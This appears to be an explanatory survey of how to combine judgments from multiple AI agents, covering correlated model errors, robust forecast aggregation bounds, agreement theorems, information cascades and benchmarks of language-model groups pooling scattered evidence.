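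In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same kinds of questions and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the split of the models' votes with the split among human annotators, which is closer to pooling probabilities than a majority vote is. By this measure, the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised the highest of these figures only to 4.0.

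Numerical estimates show more clearly why adding agents achieves so little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to problems that call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

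error = the model's overall bias + its additional error on this question + the random variation in this answer

Averaging a model's answers reduces only the third part. A median or a trimmed mean has the same limitation, because an error shared by every answer shifts the result by the full amount of that error. The random parts of a model's answers to the same question were uncorrelated, so the answers were independent in that sense. But they varied around the wrong value, and the model's error on the question accounted for about 91% of the variance across questions.

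Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth 1.10 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them were worth 1.65 independent ones. Pooling thirty answers from one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, pooling would have reduced error by 74–79%. The models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply to stronger systems.

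*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability forecasts from three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions about world events. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, which makes an average of the three worth only 1.2 independent forecasts. Spiro concludes that the models work as a single noisy source. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so some of the correlation would appear even if their evidence were independent. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of shared error. No average of their forecasts could remove this bias, because all three err in the same direction.

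### The panel and its best member

In Kohli's main dataset, the best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel of nine, and on the other datasets the best model beat the panel. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a larger gap on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

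However, identifying the best model requires questions with known answers, which the decision maker may not have. Even with no record of past performance, a decision maker would have done better by pooling than by picking a model at random. The 15 models scored 0.746 on average, and the majority vote did better than 11 of them. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5%, and their majority vote scored 72.0%.

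Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the models collectively have the answers but that voting fails to recover them. This figure is weak evidence, because if 15 programs guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Where the correlation comes from

A shared base model is the clearest cause of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama vision model and the text model it was derived from gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models also agreed more on their errors when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models agreed more on their errors too, so the correlation may not fade as models improve.

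Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about images. The mean correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Five of the 17 models came from one family. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. A decision maker can reduce this problem by giving less weight to groups of similar agents, using one of the methods described in "Estimating reliability without known answers".

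Using models from different developers doesn't remove the correlation. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. Manrique and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy gave similar answers, regardless of developer. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

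Faulty questions can also make models appear to share mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two developers all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. The models often repeated their wrong answers when asked again. The sample was too small to rule out coincidence, and the questions may have been flawed. In the Colombian test, some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not received. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing these changed the shared error by only about 5%.

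Agents may also rely on the same source. If B's temperature log and C's supplier record came from the same unreliable database, the manufacturer could discover this and count the database only once, as she did with the broken seal. A misconception that several models acquired in training is much harder to correct for, because she can't detect it from their reports.

These experiments gave every model the same question and no private evidence, which is an unfavorable case for pooling. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each of the 32 cameras had its own view of the room, so each report could add something new. Agents with different evidence can still share a bias in how they interpret it.

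### Choosing dissimilar agents

If correlation limits the value of a group, a decision maker might look for agents that make different mistakes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied this choice for yes-or-no questions. They prove that when agents err independently and a decision maker can consult only k of them, she should choose the k most accurate, so a less accurate agent can be the better choice only when the agents' errors are correlated.

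They also calculate how far correlation limits even the best possible pooling of yes-or-no answers. In their model, each agent has a hidden score on each question and gets the question wrong if the score is below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the agents and reflects how easy the question is. The rest is specific to each agent. With an unlimited number of agents, the specific parts cancel out, and the group fails whenever the common part is so low that each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. The probability of this is

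lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where ε is each agent's error rate, ρ is the correlation between their scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. On a set of medical exam questions, the average ρ between 12 models was 0.55. At that correlation, agents that are each wrong 20% of the time can't bring the group's error below about 13%, however many there are. If they were independent, the error would approach zero.

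Turkmen and colleagues then tested a selection method that starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers give the most information about the correct answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one run, so the gain over using it alone was also small. A method that penalized overlap without considering how errors were related did worse, with its error rate leveling off at around 17.3%. After the best model, it chose two that were right only 66–67% of the time.

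Averaging two numerical estimates shows why a weaker agent often isn't worth adding. Suppose the better agent's typical error is 1, the weaker agent's is x, and the correlation between their errors is r. The variance of their average is (1 + x² + 2rx)/4, so the average is more accurate than the better agent alone only if x² + 2rx is less than 3. If the errors are independent, the weaker agent improves the average as long as its typical error is less than 73% larger. With a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 23%. Unequal weights would relax this condition, but the decision maker would need to know which agent was better.

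Fortuna and Bertalanič's results fit this calculation. When they mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams that used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried from their 15 models beat a team made up only of the most accurate model.

Li and colleagues had more success when they started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the removed models had largely duplicated other strong members. All these selection methods use known answers, as do methods that learn which pairs of models to combine (see "Weighting agents by their past results").

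### What a rule can guarantee

A decision maker who knows how the agents' evidence is related can work out the right formula, and one with enough past results can estimate it. Someone facing unfamiliar agents for the first time can do neither, but she can still look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) began this line of work with two honest agents that share a prior and interpret their evidence correctly. The decision maker sees their reports but doesn't know the prior or how the evidence arises.

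Her regret is the difference between her expected Brier score and that of someone who knows all of this and also sees both agents' evidence. It equals the average squared distance between her pooled probability and the probability given all the evidence. A rule guarantees a regret of, say, 0.03 if its regret is at most 0.03 in every situation considered.

If any kind of dependence is possible, no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4. The proof uses a case like the earlier one with the two connectors, where both agents always report 0.5 although their evidence together settles the question. No rule can do better than answer 0.5, which has a Brier score of 1/4, while someone with both pieces of evidence would score 0. Knowing the prior wouldn't help. Ignoring the agents and always answering 0.5 guarantees a regret of at most 1/4, the best possible without an assumption about dependence, because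 its Brier score is 1/4 whatever happens.

Assuming conditional independence makes much better guarantees possible. If the decision maker knew the prior, the prior-corrected product would have no regret. Since she doesn't, Arieli and colleagues propose putting the average of the two reports into that formula as a guess for the prior. The regret of this rule is at most 0.0260, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.16 from the full-evidence probability. The plain average can have a regret of 0.0625, for example if the prior is one half, one agent has no evidence and the other knows the answer. The average is then always 0.25 away from the truth.

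The guarantee covers the average over all the evidence the agents might receive, so the rule can do much worse in individual cases. Suppose the manufacturer had only agents A and B, who report 0.60 and 0.43, and didn't know that the prior was 0.2. The rule would guess a prior of 0.51 and return 0.52, although the correct answer is 0.82. A prior between the two reports implies that the agents found evidence in opposite directions, but here both found evidence that raised the probability.

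No rule could do much better in the worst case. Arieli and colleagues prove that the regret can't be guaranteed to stay below (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, by constructing two situations that the decision maker can't tell apart:

- The prior is 0.19. Each agent either learns that the claim is false and reports 0, or finds evidence that raises its probability to 0.5.
- The prior is 0.81. Each agent either learns that the claim is true and reports 1, or finds evidence that lowers its probability to 0.5.

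When both agents report 0.5, the correct probability is 0.81 in the first situation and 0.19 in the second. If the two situations are equally likely, the best answer is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.309 in either case. Both agents report 0.5 with probability 0.236, so the regret is 0.236 × 0.309², or about 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) almost closed the remaining gap with a rule found by computer, which has a regret of 0.0226. When both agents are nearly certain, for example both reporting 0.1, this rule gives a more extreme answer than the earlier rules.

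Adding more agents makes the worst case worse. Suppose a large number of agents have conditionally independent evidence, and three quarters of them report 0.75 while the rest report 0.25. This can happen if the prior is 0.5 and the claim is true, but also if the prior is 0.7 and the claim is false. Someone who knew the prior would be almost certain whether the claim is true, but without it, even an unlimited number of reports may not settle the question. Arieli and colleagues extend this construction to show that the best guaranteed regret approaches 1/4 as the number of agents grows. An estimate of the prior is therefore extremely valuable when the group is large.

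Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) study an even harder problem for the decision maker in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*. The agents' evidence bears on a hidden condition, such as the state of the atmosphere, that only sets the chance of rain, whereas in the original problem it bears directly on whether the claim is true. The chance of rain might be 0.2 in one condition and 0.9 in the other, but the decision maker knows neither figure. If two agents both report 0.9, they may already be certain of the condition, in which case it would be a mistake to raise the pooled probability above 0.9.

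For two agents whose evidence is independent given the hidden condition, they propose the rule

pooled log-odds = 0.585 × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds of the reports. This is a geometric pool with slight extremizing (γ = 1.17). Its regret is at most 0.0255, compared with 0.0311 for Arieli and colleagues' average-prior rule in the same setting. No rule can guarantee less than 0.0234.

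| Assumption about the two agents | Best guarantee found | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One agent knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Conditional independence | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |
| Independence given a hidden condition that sets an unknown chance | 0.0255 | 0.0234 |

The second row covers an extreme form of shared evidence. Arieli and colleagues achieve that guarantee by giving more weight to the report further from one half, because a more confident report is more likely to come from the better-informed agent.

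Language models that answer the same question generally fit none of the last three rows, because they share some errors and neither model knows everything the other does. The low regrets in those rows therefore don't apply, and the first row guarantees the manufacturer no more than she would get by ignoring the reports. To do better, she needs some knowledge of how the agents' reports depend on each other, which she can get by testing the agents on past batches or by giving each one separate evidence. The guarantees also assume honest reports, and allowing for lies requires a different analysis (see "Limiting the influence of dishonest agents").

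## What exchanging opinions can and cannot achieve in theory

Agents that talk before they report can correct one another, but talking also makes their reports depend on each other. Whether the manufacturer gains depends on what the agents send, in what order, and how much she knows about the exchange.

### Sending evidence or sending a probability

In the medicine example, each agent's probability was as informative as the evidence behind it, but this isn't true in general. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) describes two people who want the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss. They begin by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and each has privately seen some earlier tosses. With that prior, h heads in n tosses give a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so someone who saw a single toss land heads reports 2/3, as does someone who saw three heads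 and a tail. If the first person reports 2/3 and the second reports 1/3, the correct combined probability still depends on how many tosses each saw. It is 1/2 if they saw the same number, but 3/7 if the first saw one and the second saw four.

Sending the evidence itself would solve this, but it isn't always practical. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor whose impressions of a patient are hard to encode for a program. Laws or contracts may also forbid hospitals from sharing records, and a system built for text may be unable to use another system's scans. A probability is short, and any agent can read it. Much of the theory is therefore about what agents can achieve by exchanging only probabilities.

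### Counting shared evidence once

When A shows B the lab test before they report, B's 0.82 (odds of 4.5) includes the test too, which is why the manufacturer got 0.93 instead of 0.69 earlier. One remedy is for each agent to label its report with the evidence it used. The manufacturer can then see that B's report already covers A's test, so she drops A's report and combines B's with C's to get 4.5 × 0.125/0.25 = 2.25, the correct odds. Often, though, neither report covers all the evidence in the other. For example, A and B might each have private evidence and also have seen the same broken seal. The manufacturer can then combine A's and B's reports first, counting the seal as part of their prior as before, and add C's report afterwards using the original prior.

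A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which combining two agents' opinions correctly requires knowing which evidence each agent saw. A coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and it lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Each agent sees one flip, chosen at random, so they may see the same one. Both see heads, and both report a 90% chance that the coin favors heads. If they also say which flip they saw, the correct combined probability is 0.90 for the same flip and 0.99 for different flips. If they don't, the best estimate is 0.94, which is too high if they saw the same flip and too low if they saw different ones.

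B could also remove the shared evidence before reporting. A's test multiplied B's odds by 6, so B can divide its current odds of 4.5 by 6 and report its original probability of 0.43. This is easy if B recorded how much the test changed its odds, but much harder if it read A's argument and formed only an overall impression. The manufacturer can avoid relying on such records by collecting the agents' reports before they talk, but she then loses whatever the conversation would have added, such as B noticing that A misread the test.

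Agents can also double count evidence. If A tells B about the test, B passes its new opinion to C, and C passes its own opinion to A, then A may mistake the effect of its own test for new evidence. Labels that stay attached to the evidence as it is passed on also prevent this.

### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal, even if the agents have quite different evidence. A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

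The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that the agents commonly know they are in. Agent 1's evidence divides this set into separate cases. Agent 1's posterior for the claim must be the same number q₁ in every case, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The claim's probability within the whole set is an average over these cases, so it is also q₁. Because the agents share a prior, the same argument shows that this probability equals agent 2's posterior q₂, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

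Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In an example equivalent to Aumann's, a number from 1 to 4 is drawn at random, and the claim is that it is 1 or 4. Agent 1 learns whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and agent 2 learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3, and each agent can work out the other's. Announcing the posteriors still leads them to agree. When agent 2 announces 1/3, it becomes public that the number isn't 4. If the number were 3, agent 1 would now know that the claim is false and would announce 0. So when agent 1 repeats 1/2, agent 2 can rule out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

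Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this back-and-forth always ends in agreement if each agent can receive only finitely many different pieces of information. But for any number of steps, they constructed a case in which the agents keep repeating the same two conflicting posteriors and agree only at the last step. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, added that any finite conversation, however odd it sounds, is rational in some context. The manufacturer therefore can't tell from a transcript alone whether her agents are updating correctly.

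Each agent in these theorems works out what the other must have seen, rather than bargaining toward a middle position. In the medicine example, A announces 0.60. B multiplies the odds by its own ratio of 3 and announces 0.82, which is higher than either agent's initial opinion. C then halves the odds and announces 0.69, and A and B adopt that figure. The agents have pooled all their evidence in a single pass, so the manufacturer should use the final number. If she applied the prior-corrected product to the three announcements as though they were independent, she would get 0.996.

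Aumann's assumptions are demanding, because the agents need a common prior and have to trust each other's reasoning. Aumann notes that people who respect each other still disagree about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

### When agreement pools the evidence

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the agents have combined what they know. Suppose A and B each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the claim is that the coins match. As in the earlier example of the two connectors, both report 0.5 whatever they see, although their two observations together would settle the claim. These posteriors are common knowledge from the start, so announcing them doesn't change either agent's opinion. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

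Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are mathematically rare. If one picks the probabilities at random, the exchange leads to the full-evidence answer in one step with probability 1. Suppose A's coin lands heads 51% of the time and B's lands heads 52% of the time. A now reports 0.52 after seeing heads and 0.48 after seeing tails. B can tell from the report which side A saw, so it knows whether the coins match. But this result helps little in practice, because A's two possible reports differ only slightly. If the agents round to the nearest tenth, both reports become 0.5 and the agents reach the false consensus again.

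More useful conditions concern how the agents' evidence is related. Kong and Schoenebeck measure the value of an agent's evidence by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the claim, given everything said so far. They prove that if the evidence is conditionally independent, the agents' unshared evidence is worth no more together than the sum of its separate values. So if each of n agents has at most ε left to add, the group loses at most nε by stopping. With three agents and 0.01 bits each, that is at most 0.03 bits. The coins violate the condition because, once we know whether they match, one coin reveals the other. Either coin alone is worth nothing, but the two together are worth a full bit.

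Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use a different condition, that evidence has diminishing returns. Learning A's evidence must reduce squared error by less for someone who already has B's evidence than for someone who doesn't, and this must remain true after the agents have partly revealed what they know. They say that two agents ε-agree if a quarter of the expected squared difference between their estimates is at most ε. Under the condition, each agent's expected squared distance from the full-evidence probability is then at most

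10 × ε^(1/3)

Because of the cube root, this guarantee is weak when the agents agree only moderately. Guaranteeing a typical distance of 0.1 from the full-evidence probability requires an ε of one billionth, so the agents' estimates must typically be within about 0.00006 of each other. Real cases may be much better than this worst-case bound, but the manufacturer can't use the bound to justify trusting two agents just because their estimates differ by only a few percentage points. If the condition fails slightly, the bound grows by the size of the failure.

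### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

All these theorems assume that agents know the correct prior and update on it perfectly, which may be impossible to compute. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a form of calibration that an algorithm can enforce. In its setting, a model and a doctor take turns each day predicting a new outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

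The requirement is conversation calibration. Across all the days when the doctor has just said 0.6 and the model answers 0.8 at a given round, the outcomes must average 0.8. The same must be true for every other pair of consecutive predictions, including those where the doctor answers the model. Unlike a perfect Bayesian, neither party has to take the whole conversation into account.

This is enough to force agreement. On the days in the example, replacing 0.6 with 0.8 lowers the mean squared error by (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. Each round in which the parties are more than ε apart lowers the error by more than ε² on those days. Since the error starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative, long disagreements can't be common. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of days, the parties agree on all but a share δ of the days within

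1/(ε²δ)

rounds. Scott Aaronson had proved the same rate for perfect Bayesians in 2005. It doesn't depend on how much evidence the parties hold. For agreement within 0.1 on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which is a ceiling and not a forecast.

The method can make any existing model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. With n agents, the condition only has to hold between one central agent and each of the others, in both directions, and the limit becomes 2n/(ε²δ). The parties can also exchange recommended actions, such as "ship" or "discard", instead of probabilities. If agreement means that each party judges the other's action to be within ε of the best one, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the limit is 1/(εδ).

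On the days when they agree, the final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's initial ones. However, the guarantee requires many similar questions whose answers become known, so it doesn't apply to a single batch of medicine. It also doesn't ensure that the parties pool their evidence, since the two agents with the fair coins are perfectly calibrated and still stop at 0.5.

*Collaborative Prediction* addresses that gap. It guarantees that, over a long series of days, the final predictions have an average squared error almost as low as that of the best predictor from a chosen class that uses both parties' evidence, even though the parties never show each other that evidence. The guarantee requires each party to predict as well as the best rule available to it on its own evidence, separately for every combination of its current prediction and the other party's last one.

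The guarantee also requires that whenever some joint predictor does better than a constant forecast, at least one party has a predictor on its own evidence that does better too, if only slightly. Linear predictors satisfy this condition. If a weighted sum of both parties' measurements correlates with the outcome, then at least one party's share of the sum must correlate with it, because covariances add. In the coin example, whether the coins match is not a linear function of the two coins, so the best linear predictor also gives 0.5, and the guarantee holds but is not useful.

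Collina, Gupta and colleagues also prove that some of the benefit requires the parties to respond to each other's predictions. In some cases every optimal predictor is linear, but no formula applied to the parties' first predictions comes close to the joint optimum. For example, suppose A measures the amount of contamination in a batch plus an unknown background level, and B measures only the background. B's measurement is useless by itself, so B's first estimate is the average for all batches, and no pooling rule can recover the background from it. If B hears A's estimate first, B can work out A's measurement, subtract the background and state the exact amount. Pooling the estimates before discussion, which is the simplest way to avoid double counting, would lose this benefit.

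### Agents that answer in turn

The order of the reports matters even more when agents give yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. Suppose the prior is one half and each agent receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The agents answer in turn, and each sees all the earlier answers but not the signals behind them.

The first agent follows its signal. If the second agent's signal disagrees with the first answer, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume it follows its own signal. If the first two agents both answer "yes", later agents can infer two "yes" signals, with combined odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4. A third agent with a "no" signal still has odds of 7/3 in favor of "yes", so it answers "yes" whatever its signal. Later agents learn nothing from its answer, so they face the same odds and also answer "yes". Economists call this an information cascade, and *A Bayesian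 model of information cascades* (2021) traces the standard model to Bikhchandani and colleagues.

*Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (2024) treats the process as a random walk that stops when one answer leads by two. The chance of a wrong cascade follows from looking at the agents in pairs. Starting from a tie, both signals are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09. With probability 0.42 they differ, and the tie returns. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

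0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155

The chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is about 1%, so adding more agents barely helps. If 101 agents had answered without seeing each other's answers, their majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The 0.155 probability of a wrong cascade depends on how agents handle ties. *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) notes that agents in the original model toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. This makes the second answer less informative and raises the probability to 0.247.

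A few independent agents are enough to prevent a permanent error. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) let the agent in position t ignore the others with probability c/t, for a suitable constant c, so the number of agents that act alone grows only with the logarithm of t. The chance of a wrong answer still falls in proportion to 1/t, the fastest possible rate.

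Reporting probabilities also removes the problem in this example. After two "yes" signals, a third agent would report 0.70 if its own signal was "no" and 0.93 if it was "yes". It would have answered "yes" in either case, but the probability reveals which signal it received, so later agents can use that evidence. The last agent's report then reflects every agent's signal, if all the agents before it updated correctly.

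### Repeated averaging

Working out what others must have seen is difficult, and a much simpler model, dating back to Morris DeGroot's work in 1974, doesn't require it. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and those of the agents it listens to. Suppose A and C each give half their weight to themselves and half to B, while B gives half to itself and a quarter each to A and C. If A, B and C start at 0.60, 0.43 and 0.11, they converge on 0.39.

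The result is a linear pool of the initial opinions. Its weights, which measure each agent's final influence, satisfy

influence of j = sum over all agents i of (influence of i × weight that i gives to j)

and add up to 1. Mathematically, they are the stationary distribution of the weight matrix. They are unique, and the opinions converge, if every agent can influence every other at least indirectly and the opinions don't cycle. Here B's influence is 1/2, while A and C have 1/4 each. An agent is influential if influential agents listen to it, whether or not it has good evidence. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that this kind of averaging ignores how neighbors' information overlaps. B hears its own earlier opinion back from A and C and counts it again.

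Lee, Lawry and Winfield (2018), in *Combining Opinion Pooling and Evidential Updating for Multi-Agent Consensus*, study agents that combine opinions while new evidence is still arriving. Their simulations had 100 agents and two hypotheses. In each round, a few randomly chosen agents adopted a common opinion:

pooled log-odds = w × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ)

Here k is the number of agents in the pool and ℓ₁ to ℓₖ are their log-odds. Every agent also had a small chance of receiving direct evidence, which multiplied its odds by 9. When w = 1 (the multiplicative pool), evidence that one agent received keeps its full strength. A smaller w weakens it and a larger w strengthens it.

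For every pool size and rate of evidence tested, some range of w made the population reach consensus faster than direct evidence alone. Consensus meant that 90% of the agents gave the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9. But speed is a lenient test, because the pooling rule can make agents more confident by counting the same evidence twice. If three agents at 0.60 pool with w = 1, all of them move to 0.77. If they pool again without any new evidence, they move to 0.97. The direct evidence in the simulations always favored the true hypothesis, so this overconfidence did less harm than it would with misleading evidence.

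Agents may pass on their way of reading evidence along with their conclusions. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, model agents that pool both their beliefs and their views of how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. The agents never check these interpretations against data, so conversation alone makes them converge to one shaped by the most influential agents. The group can then become confident of a hypothesis that it would have rejected if its members had shared only beliefs. If every agent reads its own data correctly at the start, sharing interpretations can't improve learning and sometimes harms it. If some agents misread their data, sharing can correct the group or mislead it, depending on whose interpretation dominates. In the medicine example, if A believes that its test has a likelihood ratio of 30, it does more damage by persuading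 other agents to read such tests the same way than by reporting one exaggerated probability.

### Which networks carry the evidence

The designer of a system of agents can choose which other agents' predictions each agent sees. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in a model introduced by Kearns, Roth and Ryu. The agents act in a fixed order. Each sees one measurement and the predictions of a limited number of earlier agents, makes the best linear prediction from these, and passes on only that prediction. The benchmark is the best linear prediction from all d measurements.

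Agents may fail to combine their information even if every measurement appears somewhere in the network. In the example with the background level, if B acts before A and never hears back, B's prediction doesn't reflect its measurement, so A can't correct for the background. A later agent would have to measure the background again.

Bateni and colleagues study chains in which each agent hears from only one predecessor. They show that with three or more measurements, no finite chain length guarantees the best prediction for every distribution, even if the designer knows the distribution and chooses who measures what. With suitably scaled data, the worst-case excess squared error of the best chain of D agents lies between 1/(640D) and 1/(D + 1), so it shrinks only slowly as the chain gets longer.

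If each agent instead hears two predecessors, a suitable network reproduces the best linear prediction exactly. Its longest path needs a number of agents proportional to d if the designer knows the distribution, and to d log d if one network must work for every distribution. The total number of agents grows as d² in both cases, and no design can improve on these rates. This construction is mainly of theoretical interest because each step needs a very large constant number of agents. With three predecessors and a known distribution, a longest path of d agents is enough.

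These results favor networks with several incoming connections over simple pipelines, but the agents in the model fit their weights to the true distribution, which lets them allow for any overlap between the predictions they receive. An agent that has to guess the overlap could count the same evidence twice, and extra connections would give it more opportunities to do so.

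## How well language models pool scattered evidence

Some facts matter only in combination, as with the two fair coins, and agents that hold such facts have to exchange the facts themselves. To test whether groups do this, psychologists use a task called a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in the group gets the shared facts, which favor a wrong option. Each member also gets private facts, and only the private facts taken together reveal the right option. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

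Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the following example. Four village leaders, played by language models, must choose an evacuation site during a break in heavy rain. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with plenty of supplies, and that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school that lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails there, though not the driveway. Each leader also knows one of these facts:

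- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. But a leader who knows only that a truck was heading for the tunnel has no reason to avoid East Town. Pooling the leaders' probabilities wouldn't help much either, because all four consider North Hill unlikely, so the average is low too, and a fact that leaves its holder's probability unchanged has no effect on the prior-corrected product.

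### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, HiddenBench, from 65 such tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of human groups and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each had only the shared facts and its own private fact. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and gave three of the tasks to groups of four people.

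| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

The figures give the share of group members who chose the right option. Discussion raised accuracy, but only to 30.1%, which is no better than guessing among three options. Models that did the tasks well alone didn't always do well in a group. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than when it had all the facts.

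To find out where pooling fails, Li and colleagues made each agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy then reached 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents can therefore combine the facts once they see them, but they fail to mention their private facts and ask for those of the others. Weaker groups quickly settled on the option that the shared facts favored, while members of better groups remarked when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

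Milder remedies had mixed results. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23% to 47% on three tasks. Adding one agent with instructions to dissent raised it to 49%, but the same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. Extending the discussion from 15 to 20 rounds didn't help. Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. The improvement was 35 points with three agents and under one point with seven, although each group size had different tasks.

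Three models scored 73–80% with a short discussion protocol, compared with 4–17% in ordinary discussion. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option may be wrong. All agents then summarize the evidence before voting. The true gain may be smaller, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17% in these baseline runs but 55% after ordinary discussion on the whole benchmark. The standard prompts also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may partly explain why they didn't share some of their private facts.

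### Controlling who speaks

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate program in charge of the discussion. After every message, each agent gives the program a probability for each option, and the program averages them. It also estimates how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added a new fact. It then either asks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or asks the agent that has spoken least to add a new fact or simply to contribute. The discussion ends after a fixed number of rounds or when it meets a stopping condition. In some versions, the program can also call a vote.

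Before making a request, the program tries out the alternatives and scores the state of the discussion each would produce. The limit on how far a request may fall short of the best alternative comes from earlier discussions. If new discussions resemble the earlier ones, the program's first choice stays within that limit with a probability set in advance. This guarantee covers only the score after one more message, not the final answer.

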